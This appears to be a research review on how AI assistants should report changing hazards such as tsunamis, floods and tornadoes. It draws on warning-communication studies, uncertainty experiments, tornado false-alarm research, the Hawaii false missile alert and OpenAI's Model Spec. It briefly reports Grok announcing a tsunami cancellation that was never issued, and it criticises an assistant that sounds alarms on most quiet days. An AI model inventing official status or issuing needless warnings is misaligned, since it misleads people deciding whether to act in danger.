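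The closest work is *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), which uses questions, some of them about visas, from ApplyBoard, a company that advises people who want to study abroad. The researchers grade each answer as correct, partial or wrong, and check it against authoritative references when the rule varies by country or over time. They don't count a partial answer as wrong if it includes the main content. By that standard, "You don't need a visa for Puerto Rico" might well be graded partial, even though two people who relied on it couldn't board their flight. An audit for travellers should fail any answer that omits something they need to board.

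Researchers could build such an audit from official records. The FCDO's update histories give the time of each change, and the National Archives keeps earlier versions of the department's advice. The FCDO also publishes its advice as structured data, with fields for the time of the latest update and a description of what changed. Researchers could ask several assistants the same question every few hours, on behalf of travellers of several nationalities, and compare each answer with the advice in force at the time.

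They would need to choose the countries carefully. On a random sample, a model that never searched could score about as well as the July 2025 list, which got 48 out of 50 right a year later, and still tell people that Qatar was at Level 1. At least half of the questions should be about places where the advice had changed in the past few days.

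## Experiments with people: how to word a warning and an uncertain answer

An assistant that has found the right advice still has to word it so that people understand it and act in time. Researchers have tested the wording of official warnings for decades, and others have recently begun to test how people react when an AI system's answer states that it may be wrong. Warning researchers want officials to sound certain, but many AI researchers want models to express doubt.

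### The contents of a complete warning

*Communication of emergency public warnings* (Mileti and Sorenson, 1990) drew on more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them. Researchers still judge warnings by five kinds of content from this tradition. The definitions below follow *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018), and the examples are for a walker on a tidal island.

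| Content | What people need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who is sending the warning | "The coastguard warns" |
| Hazard | What the threat is and what it can do | "The rising tide will cover the causeway with fast, deep water" |
| Place | Which area and which people are at risk | "Anyone on the island or the causeway" |
| Time | When to act and how long there is to do it | "Be back on shore by 10:00" |
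| Guidance | What to do to be safer | "Leave now. If water already covers the causeway, stay on the island and call for help" |

"Conditions can be dangerous, so check locally before you go" is a poor warning by this standard because it gives no source, place or time, and its only guidance is to ask someone else.

PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* recommends saying when the threat ends as well as when it starts. Sutton (2025) advises describing the place by familiar landmarks, which an assistant can do if it knows where the user is.

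Researchers in this tradition also break the response to a warning into steps. People have to understand the message, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. Meanwhile, they look for confirmation, a behavior called milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes milling as basic human nature, whatever the hazard, technology or source of the warning.

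Some questions to assistants are probably milling, which means trying to confirm a warning before acting on it. Someone whose phone has just sounded an alert may ask, "Is this tsunami warning real?" An outdated answer is especially harmful then, because the person has already received the correct warning and is deciding whether to believe it.

### Short and long alerts

US authorities can send text messages, called Wireless Emergency Alerts, to mobile phones in a chosen area. Each alert is limited to 90 or 360 characters, according to *A decade of wireless emergency alerts*. Much of the recent research is about what people lose when a warning is that short.

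In the tsunami experiment, Sutton and colleagues asked 401 American adults, nearly all Californians, to imagine that they were alone in a holiday home on the coast at 10:20 in the morning. Each person then saw one of four messages on a picture of a phone:

- the official message that the National Weather Service's office in Eureka, California, issued on 11 March 2011
- a revised version with named cities, clearer effects and more specific instructions
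- a single message of 140 characters
- the revised version, split into eleven messages of 140 characters

The single short message did worst. People rated their understanding of it at 4.27 out of 6, compared with 4.73 for the official message and 4.95 for the revised one. They also rated it less helpful for deciding what to do than the revised message (4.41 compared with 5.06). The eleven-part version did about as well as the long one. These effects are modest, since the choice of message explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings of understanding and 3% in ratings of help with deciding.

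The short message included all five contents briefly, so mentioning each one isn't enough. People seem to need some detail about what the wave could do and exactly where it would arrive.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that more specific wording could improve existing tsunami messages. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against very short messages, because the revised message was not statistically significantly better than the official one on any measure. The wording also had no detectable effect on whether people said they would act before seeking confirmation.

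The revised message caused more fear than the short one, but leaving out detail doesn't necessarily keep people calm. In earlier focus groups, some people became extremely anxious because they couldn't tell from a message whether they or their families were in danger.

Other researchers found similar problems with warnings about a nuclear explosion, which few people know how to respond to. *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* used four focus groups and 31 interviews, and participants often found short alerts confusing and hard to believe. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues varied the amount of information in the warnings. According to Sutton and colleagues, people who received more information understood the warning better, felt more able to decide and expected to delay less.

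Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, turned this research into templates for officials. Standard wording may help even when an alert is already complete. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, compared alerts in a standard format, called the Warning Lexicon, with alerts like those officials send now. Participants understood the standard alerts better, believed them more and were more confident that they could take the recommended action, even when the current-style alerts had all five contents.

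An assistant has no 140-character limit, so it is more likely to put "leave now" after paragraphs of background than to say too little. The tsunami experiment can't show how long an answer should be, because it included no medium-length message. But reviewers of earlier tsunami bulletins recommended putting the most important information first, and that advice applies easily to an assistant.

### Probabilities, advice and icy roads

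Researchers in this tradition want warnings to sound certain even when the effects are uncertain and conditions are changing. That is hard to do honestly when a forecast gives a 20% chance of danger. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested whether people without training can use such a probability. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the three experiments in detail.

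Psychology students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. Under the cost-loss rule, students should have salted when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Those who played well earned a few real dollars.

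In the first experiment, every student saw a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. The second also saw a computer's advice, such as "Salting is recommended under these circumstances." The third also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and the fourth saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in half of the game and 6.5°F in the other half.

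The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. The costs are nightly averages, calculated from the chance of freezing to remove the effect of luck.

| Forecast | Cost above the best possible, accurate half | Cost above the best possible, inaccurate half | Trust (1 to 5) | Didn't salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 | 51% |
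| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 | 51% |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 | 65% |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 | 54% |

Both groups that were given numbers made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than the group given only a temperature. Plain advice hardly helped, although it was always right by the cost-loss rule and following it every night would have given a perfect score.

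However, none of the groups played well. In the accurate half, perfect decisions would have cost an average of $924 a night, and salting every night would have cost $1,000. Even the best group averaged about $1,013.

The last column matters most for serious hazards. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, students who were given percentages were the most likely to risk not salting. About twenty of them described a percentage at which they would salt, averaging 31%, nearly twice the correct figure. A camper who hears "a 20% chance of flooding" could make the same mistake, though for the campers by the river the right threshold was 10% or far lower. So an assistant that gives a probability should also say whether it is high enough to act on.

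Students with numbers trusted the forecasts more throughout, but when the errors doubled, their trust didn't fall significantly less than the others' did, although the title of the 2012 paper might suggest otherwise. The numbers did help them keep making good decisions. In the inaccurate half, on nights when salting was the right choice, students with numbers salted more often than before (72%, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

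Even this advantage depended on which forecasts came first. Another 134 students received the inaccurate forecasts first, and the format made no significant difference to their decisions or trust. They also trusted the later, accurate forecasts less. If an assistant starts quoting probabilities after several bad answers, the probabilities may no longer affect its users' decisions or trust.

In the second experiment, LeClerc tried to make the advice more effective by explaining it. Some students read the arithmetic behind the recommendations, and others read a comparison with tossing a coin many times. Neither explanation improved average costs or trust. Students with advice did make fewer wrong choices near the threshold, about 35% compared with 41% for those with only a temperature.

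The third experiment combined advice with numbers. The average cost was $1,034 a night when the advice came with a percentage and $1,054 when it came with a frequency, compared with $1,121 for a temperature alone. LeClerc argues that the combination keeps the benefits of both, including less gambling at low probabilities, but the results don't really support the claim about gambling. Near the threshold, students failed to salt in 60% of cases with advice and a percentage and 51% with advice and a frequency, compared with 55% for the control group, and no group in that experiment had numbers without advice. Giving both still seems sensible, since it did no harm and people with different tolerance for risk need the number.

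### Uncertainty about present facts

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied uncertainty about present facts in five experiments with 5,780 people. Somebody could in principle find out such facts, whereas a forecast is uncertain because nobody can know the future.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a statistic, such as an estimate that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.

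Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence explicitly saying the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures. When the text only called a figure "estimated", readers didn't see it as any more uncertain.

The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, in an article about unemployment. Among the 1,531 readers who answered the questions, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" considered the figure more uncertain but didn't trust it less.

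These results suggest that admitting uncertainty need not destroy trust. But none of the readers had to act on the number. Preserving trust also isn't always the right goal. For example, users should have less trust in an answer based on a page of flood warnings that is eleven hours old.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Researchers who study AI advice distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also draws this distinction and warns that conversation records show what users write next but reveal little about what they believe or decide afterwards.

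*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how much people rely on AI answers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an invented search assistant. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, and half were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems").

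When the assistant expressed no doubt, people agreed with it 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. When it expressed doubt in the first person, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. General doubt had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. A fourth group had no assistant and got 74% right, so the first-person wording roughly restored the accuracy that people had lost by using a bad assistant.

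Kim and colleagues added the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when the answer expressed doubt, compared with 23% when it didn't. Random doubt would help people less if the assistant were usually right, and wording such as "I'm not sure, but the beach may be closed" could weaken a warning that people ought to follow.

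The exact wording of an uncertain answer strongly affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "It's most likely". The shares are all multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses. Still, most people seem to read very little doubt into "most likely".

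The 75% agreement in the medical experiment includes people who checked and reached the same answer as the assistant, so it need not conflict with these shares. Even the group without an assistant gave the same answers as the assistant 58% of the time.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were again wrong. Three groups also saw the model's uncertainty, each in a different form, and a fourth saw only the answers.

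| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| A diagram with a score for each step of the argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Coloured highlighting on uncertain words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

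None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The diagram made them check less, perhaps because it looked as though somebody had already done the checking. The displays differed both in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the changes. It does show that adding detail about uncertainty can reduce checking.

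Lower trust doesn't always change behaviour either. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed which claims in an AI answer had evidence behind them. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

### Three different admissions

In these experiments, the AI expressed doubt about its answer without explaining why. When a hazard changes over time, the reason for the doubt matters because it determines what the user should do next.

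| What is uncertain | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The future | "This morning's forecast gives a 20% chance of flooding tonight" | Precautions now, and later forecasts |
| Whether old information still holds | "This river reading is eight hours old" | A newer reading |
| What a check would find | "I haven't looked for flood alerts" | Looking, which may take seconds |

"Conditions can change, so please verify" could mean any of these. A user may think it means the weather could change, when the assistant never checked the current conditions. According to van der Bles and colleagues, earlier psychological research suggests that people intuitively distinguish uncertainty about the future from uncertainty about facts that somebody could find out. A vague caveat therefore leaves out a distinction that many users would understand.

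The distinction also affects what the assistant should do before it answers. Searching won't remove the 20% chance of flooding, so the assistant should help the user decide whether to move. If it hasn't looked for alerts but has a tool that can, it should use the tool. Saying that it hasn't checked is a good substitute only when it can't check.

Joslyn and LeClerc's experiments deal with uncertainty about the future, and Kim's and Villavicencio's with general doubt about whether an answer is right. None of them tests an answer that was correct eight hours ago, or compares the wording "my information is old" with "I have not checked".

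### A generic disclaimer or a dated statement

An assistant that has read a coastal forecast could end its answer with "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" or with "Forecast issued at 06:00, next due at 18:00." The second ending is probably better, but experiments support only parts of the argument for it.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which natural-language disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. They also point out that the major AI services already display such warnings, yet users still often accept incorrect answers. One plausible reason is that showing the same warning under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

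The experiments with tsunami messages and unemployment figures indirectly support the dated statement. Time is one of the five contents of a complete warning, but the longer tsunami messages improved several contents at once, so they don't show what a time contributes alone. People also trusted precise ranges more than vague sentences, but a range shows how far off a number might be, not how old it is. A time does show age, but readers can use it only if they know how fast the hazard changes.

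The rest is inference. Users should be able to work out from the two times how old the forecast is and when to check again, even if they reopen the conversation hours later. But this only works if the assistant includes the line. A one-sentence instruction to disclose missing alerts mostly failed in Fadurudeen's weather assistant, so the software may have to add the line instead.

A dated statement could also mislead people. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to trust AI answers with references, even when the references are invented or irrelevant. A precise time could also win undeserved trust, especially if the model made it up. Readers might also take "Next due at 18:00" to mean that nothing will change before then. That is roughly true of a scheduled forecast but wrong for a flash flood warning, which can come at any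 time.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving people the same forecast at 07:00 or at 17:00, with a generic disclaimer, a dated statement or neither, and recording who opens a link to the latest version. A good statement would produce many more checks at 17:00 than at 07:00. The total number of checks alone would be misleading, because a disclaimer that made people distrust everything, including an hour-old forecast, would also raise it.

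### From answers in a survey to action in danger

Most of the alert experiments measure what people say they would do. In the tsunami experiment, average ratings for acting before seeking confirmation were between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 6, so participants thought they would act fairly readily. But according to the National Academies, most people who receive a real warning look for confirmation first. They may also take time to find their families and prepare to leave, which participants didn't have to do because they were imagining a holiday alone.

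Many people also don't follow advice in real evacuations. LeClerc cites a report that 40% of Gulf Coast residents didn't comply with mandatory evacuation orders for Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death". The figure doesn't measure the gap between intention and action, because nobody asked these residents beforehand what they would do.

People's reports of what they have just done can be unreliable too. In the medical experiment, people reported basing 64% to 72% of their answers partly on reading the linked sources, but the software recorded a click for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. Anyone testing whether a disclaimer makes users check the forecast should therefore record clicks.

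The road-salting game avoids this problem by measuring decisions, with small amounts of real money at stake. But the students playing it learned the result after every night and could adjust their next decision. A walker who misjudges the tide may drown, and no ethical experiment can reproduce that risk.

Comparisons between messages are more reliable than the intentions people report. If everyone overstates their readiness to leave by about the same amount, the clearer message will still score higher. The comparison can fail when something other than understanding keeps people from leaving. Clearer wording alone won't help a family with no car to leave, though the warning could tell them where to catch a bus.

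## Field studies: what people do when warnings come, fail or conflict

The experiments with alerts and road salting could vary one thing at a time, but nobody in them was in danger. Other researchers interview people after real disasters or compare casualties between places with different warning records. Causes are harder to separate in these studies, but the warnings are about real danger.

### Five questions between a warning and a response

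*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to describe how people decide whether to protect themselves. The process starts with a warning, a sign of danger such as the sea drawing back, or the behaviour of others, such as neighbours packing their cars. People must then receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, a tornado warning on an English-language radio station did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

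People combine the new information with what they already believe about the threat, the possible precautions and whoever is giving the advice. They then face five questions, shown here for a tsunami alert.

| Step | Question | For someone at home near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" | Is the alert genuine and still in force? |
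| Assess the risk | "Do I need to take protective action?" | Could the water reach this street? |
| Look for options | "What can be done to achieve protection?" | Drive inland, walk uphill or go upstairs |
| Compare the options | "What is the best method of protection?" | Walk, because traffic may block the road |
| Act | "Does protective action need to be taken now?" | Yes, the first wave is due within the hour |

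Few people go through every step in this order. People who completely trust a source may leave at once when it tells them to, even if it doesn't explain why. Otherwise, the more questions a warning leaves open, the longer people are likely to spend looking for answers. Practical obstacles can also stop people who have decided to leave.

### How people look for confirmation

Milling, the search for confirmation, can begin at any of the five steps. If people can't answer a question with a clear yes or no, they work out what they need to know, where to find it and whether they need it now. Lindell and Perry warn that this cycle can repeat until it is too late to act.

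Field studies have found that people facing an imminent disaster may contact many others over minutes to hours to confirm a warning. Spending an hour on this may do no harm two days before a hurricane, but even a few minutes can be too long for a tornado, so American officials tell people to shelter as soon as they receive a tornado warning. People search more when they think they have time, and they can be wrong about that. Confirming the warning also makes people more likely to follow the advice, so the search has some value despite the delay.

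People typically check a warning with a different source, through a different channel. Many want to ask the authorities, but emergency lines are often busy, so they rely on the news media, friends and neighbours. In one study that Lindell and Perry cite, half of the respondents followed the news at least hourly. After the first eruptions of Mount St. Helens in 1980, many nearby residents listened to the radio for news four or more times a day.

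An AI assistant suits this kind of search because it is another source on another channel and can answer when the phone lines are busy. But a calm answer can end the search too early. In the model, someone who gets a clear "no" to the first question has no reason to ask the second. People also tend to keep seeing a situation as normal despite evidence that it isn't, so someone hoping to hear "conditions are calm" might stop there instead of turning on the radio. This is an inference from the model, since the studies behind it predate AI assistants.

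An assistant could also shorten the search. If a user asks whether a tsunami alert is real, the assistant could confirm that it was in force at 14:05, say that the user's street is in the evacuation zone, name the nearest high ground and tell the user to leave now. That reply would answer all five questions, whereas confirming only that the alert is genuine would answer one.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

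Many forecasters worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore later warnings. They measure false alarms with this ratio:

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no event ÷ all warnings

The false-alarm rate in the campers' example was the share of safe occasions on which a check signals danger, whereas the false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Suppose that in 1,000 days a county has four tornado warnings and one tornado, which comes on a day with a warning. The false-alarm ratio is 75%, but the false-alarm rate is only 0.3%. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

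*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for other differences. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

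These effects are large, and casualties are the outcome that matters most. But casualty records don't show whether anybody ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can only account for differences that researchers have measured.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone between 2008 and 2010, in 17 counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. They asked people what they had done, and finished the interviews within a month of each event.

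People had little idea how common false alarms were. When asked to rate their frequency from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. In the full statistical analysis, the actual share of false alarms didn't predict what people believed, and their beliefs didn't predict whether they acted.

For each 10-percentage-point increase in the actual ratio, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The odds of acting were also less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one.

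Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the reverse. In 2016, they surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Participants put the false-alarm ratio in their area at 39% on average, while the actual average was about 87%. Again, people's estimates were unrelated to the actual ratios. But this time the actual ratio had no clear effect on whether people said they had acted, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had.

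### Why the studies disagree

| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries | Action reported within a month | Action reported after a past tornado |
| Where the actual ratio was higher | More deaths and injuries | Less action | No clear difference |
| Where people thought it was higher | Not part of the comparison | No clear difference | Slightly more action |

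The two studies agree that people don't know their local false-alarm ratio. They conflict over how the actual ratio affects whether people act, and not simply because the later surveys were too small to find an effect. A rough calculation from Lim and colleagues' first pair of surveys suggests that when the ratio is 10 percentage points higher, the odds of acting are between 3% lower and 15% higher. The 18% drop in the earlier study is well outside that range.

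Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people, but their result is less certain because everyone in a county had the same actual false alarm ratio, which left only 17 values to compare. If the counties with fewer false alarms also had stronger or more visible tornadoes, people there would have acted more for that reason. Only 11% of the people in the sample responded, and the researchers called only landlines. They advise significant caution in interpreting the result.

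The southeastern surveys have the opposite problem, because false alarms were common almost everywhere. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. If people stop listening once most warnings are wrong, raising the false alarm ratio from 85% to 95% may make little difference. The average county had also had only about a dozen warnings, so its false alarm ratio depended heavily on luck, which tends to hide any real effect. And participants were recalling a tornado that may have happened years earlier.

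People who perceived more false alarms may have acted more because they follow the weather closely, which could lead them both to notice false alarms and to take warnings seriously. In that case, the false alarms wouldn't be causing the action. Lim and colleagues also mention a study of Nebraska students that found the opposite, in which those who thought false alarms were common sheltered less.

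People also mean different things by a false alarm. In the phone interviews, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some accused forecasters of lying. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a fault. A county's false alarm ratio is based only on whether a tornado touched down in the warned area during the warning, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from bad warnings.

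Frequent false alarms probably make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings in some places, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had desensitised many residents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The agency then tried to reduce false alarms. The share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but forecasters also detected a smaller share of the storms.

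Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and warning times affect casualties about equally, so the agency may not be able to reduce deaths by accepting more of one kind of error to avoid the other. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they can't decide. In their surveys, people felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and their anger did not rise significantly. While 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow directions, 55% said they would look for more information before deciding. False alarms may therefore make people spend longer looking for confirmation, and some now look for it through an AI assistant.

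### Hawaii's false missile alert, 13 January 2018

The tornado warnings in these studies expired, but in Hawaii officials had to tell people that an alert on their phones was wrong. A state emergency worker mistook a drill for an emergency and sent a real alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The worker's agency didn't require a second officer to confirm such an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

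The first of the times below is from All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018), and the others are from MPR News (2018).

| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 am | The agency sent the alert to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:09 | It told Governor David Ige that the alert was false |
| 8:20 | It posted on Twitter and Facebook that there was no missile threat |
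| 8:24 | Ige shared the post, after a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sent a correction through the alert system |

The agency therefore knew within two minutes that the alert was false but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received it. Meanwhile, people who called 911 to check often couldn't get through, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. This fits Lindell and Perry's account of people calling the authorities and finding the lines busy.

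Nicole McGinnis, an official at the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told senators that the alert and the slow correction had caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes "confusion, fear and uncertainty", which may be more accurate. Disaster researchers find that panic is rare, and looking for shelter is a sensible response to a missile alert.

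The effect on later trust is less clear. In a statement that day, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged that such false alarms "can erode public confidence" in the alert system. That is likely, but to measure the loss, researchers would have to compare residents' trust before and after the alert and see whether it recovered. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both kinds of error in tornado warnings lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond in future.

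#### What a retraction needs

The timeline suggests that a retraction should go out through the same channel as the original message. A post on Twitter can't reach everyone who received an alert on their phone, and some who see it may wonder whether the account is genuine. Officials should prepare the wording and procedure in advance, because they will be under pressure when they need them. The retraction should identify the alert it withdraws, state that the alert was a mistake and tell people they can leave shelter.

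For the first part of those 38 minutes, until 8:20, there was no public correction, so an assistant should have treated the alert as real and told people to shelter. That advice would have proved unnecessary, but an assistant that called the alert false because it found no news of a missile would have been guessing. Grok did something similar during the July 2025 tsunami, when it announced a cancellation that the warning centre had not made.

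Between 8:20 and 8:45, the official channels gave conflicting information. An assistant that read only the alert feed would have kept telling people to shelter. The best answer would have reported, with sources, that the state agency had posted at 8:20 that there was no missile threat, and that the alert system hadn't yet sent a correction. Users could then have understood why their phones still showed the warning.

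Assistants also need to correct their own mistakes, which is harder because most of them only reply when a user writes. If an assistant wrongly says at 10:00 that a beach has no alerts, it may have no way to tell the user at 10:30. If the user writes again, the correction should come first, even if the new question is about what to pack: "At 10:00 I told you there were no alerts. That was wrong. A flood warning is in force, so stay off the beach."

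### How many people ask AI in an emergency

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many people consult an AI assistant during an emergency. The nearest figures are about news. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of American adults said they turn first to a chatbot for information about a breaking news event, compared with 36% for their preferred news organisation, 28% for a search engine and 19% for social media.

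The 1% probably understates how many people would see an AI answer. The poll asked only about the first source, and people checking a warning often try several. Search engines may also show an AI summary above the results, so some of the 28% may read one without thinking of it as using a chatbot. In an August 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 9% of adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% said they never did. Even 1% of a million adults under a tsunami warning would be 10,000 people.

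The Reuters Institute, which surveys news audiences in many countries, found that 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. In the same research, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots and 37% trusted most news, according to The Decoder. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trusted the news they got from them. People who trust chatbots are more likely to use them, so those who ask one about a warning will probably believe the answer more readily than the average person would.

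These figures are hard to compare with trust in officials. AP-NORC Center's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment*, a US poll from September 2025, found that 39% of adults were confident that the National Weather Service was prepared for a disaster in their neighbourhood, and 56% were confident that local first responders were. The poll did not ask whether people believed their warnings, so the 39% and the 20% don't show that people trust forecasters about twice as much as chatbots. A useful survey would describe one flood warning and ask people whom they would believe if an official alert and an assistant disagreed.

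### An assistant that warns every day

If a user asks about local hazards on 100 days and an official alert is in force on two of them, an assistant that warns of danger every time has a false-alarm ratio of 98%. Fadurudeen's blind assistant raised at least a moderate alarm in 47% of the quiet places. At that rate, it would give about 46 false alarms on the 98 quiet days, so about 96% of its alarms would be false even if it also warned on both days with alerts. Both ratios are well above the 75% for tornado warnings.

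Whatever its psychological effect, the daily warning gives users no information about whether an alert is in force. The chance of an alert is 2% before the user asks, and still 2% after they read a warning that appears every day. Users who learn to skip the warning lose nothing until the assistant reports a real alert in much the same words.

Users might then ignore the real alert, but this is an extrapolation from the tornado studies. The effect could be weaker than for tornadoes, because people who ask an assistant about a hazard are already paying attention. It could also be stronger, because they would see false alarms far more often and could reasonably consider them unjustified. Lim and colleagues' advice to warn when in doubt doesn't support the daily warning, because they were writing for forecasters who had some evidence of a tornado. An assistant that hasn't checked has no evidence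 of a hazard.

Users who distrust the assistant might also come to distrust the official alerts it passes on, or they might judge the two separately. The tornado studies can't show which, because they didn't involve a second source that repeated the warnings. A company could find out by randomly giving some users a general caution with every answer and others a warning only when an official alert is in force. When a real alert comes, the company could compare how many people in each group open the official page.

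## Written rules for assistants, and three worked answers

AI companies publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. The rules relevant to hazards are mostly general ones about honesty and harm, so a model has to apply them to specific cases, such as a question from somebody about to cross a causeway.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how its GPT models should behave. The October 2025 version includes a commitment to easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also covers unclear requests, for which the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. If someone asks about "the island", the assistant has to ask which island. It can probably mention the tide before asking about their fitness.

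OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. For example, a user might ask, "Now that the tsunami warning is over, can we go back to the harbour?" while the warning is still in force.

In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" is useful here because an assistant that hasn't looked for alerts shouldn't imply that it has.

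When users may be about to make a mistake, the new version also asks the model to raise "overlooked consequences" but leave the decision to them, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An assistant could therefore tell a walker that missing the tide means waiting on the island until one in the morning, and let the walker decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A model clearly shouldn't invent a cancelled warning, but it is much less clear whether it should pass on a tide time from an undated web page.

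OpenAI presents all this as a goal. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "a north star for intended behavior", and the company admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental setting to its Agents API, off by default, that gives the model the current time at intervals. This probably won't be enough on its own, since models in the TicToc tests made little use of the elapsed time even when the conversation included it explicitly.

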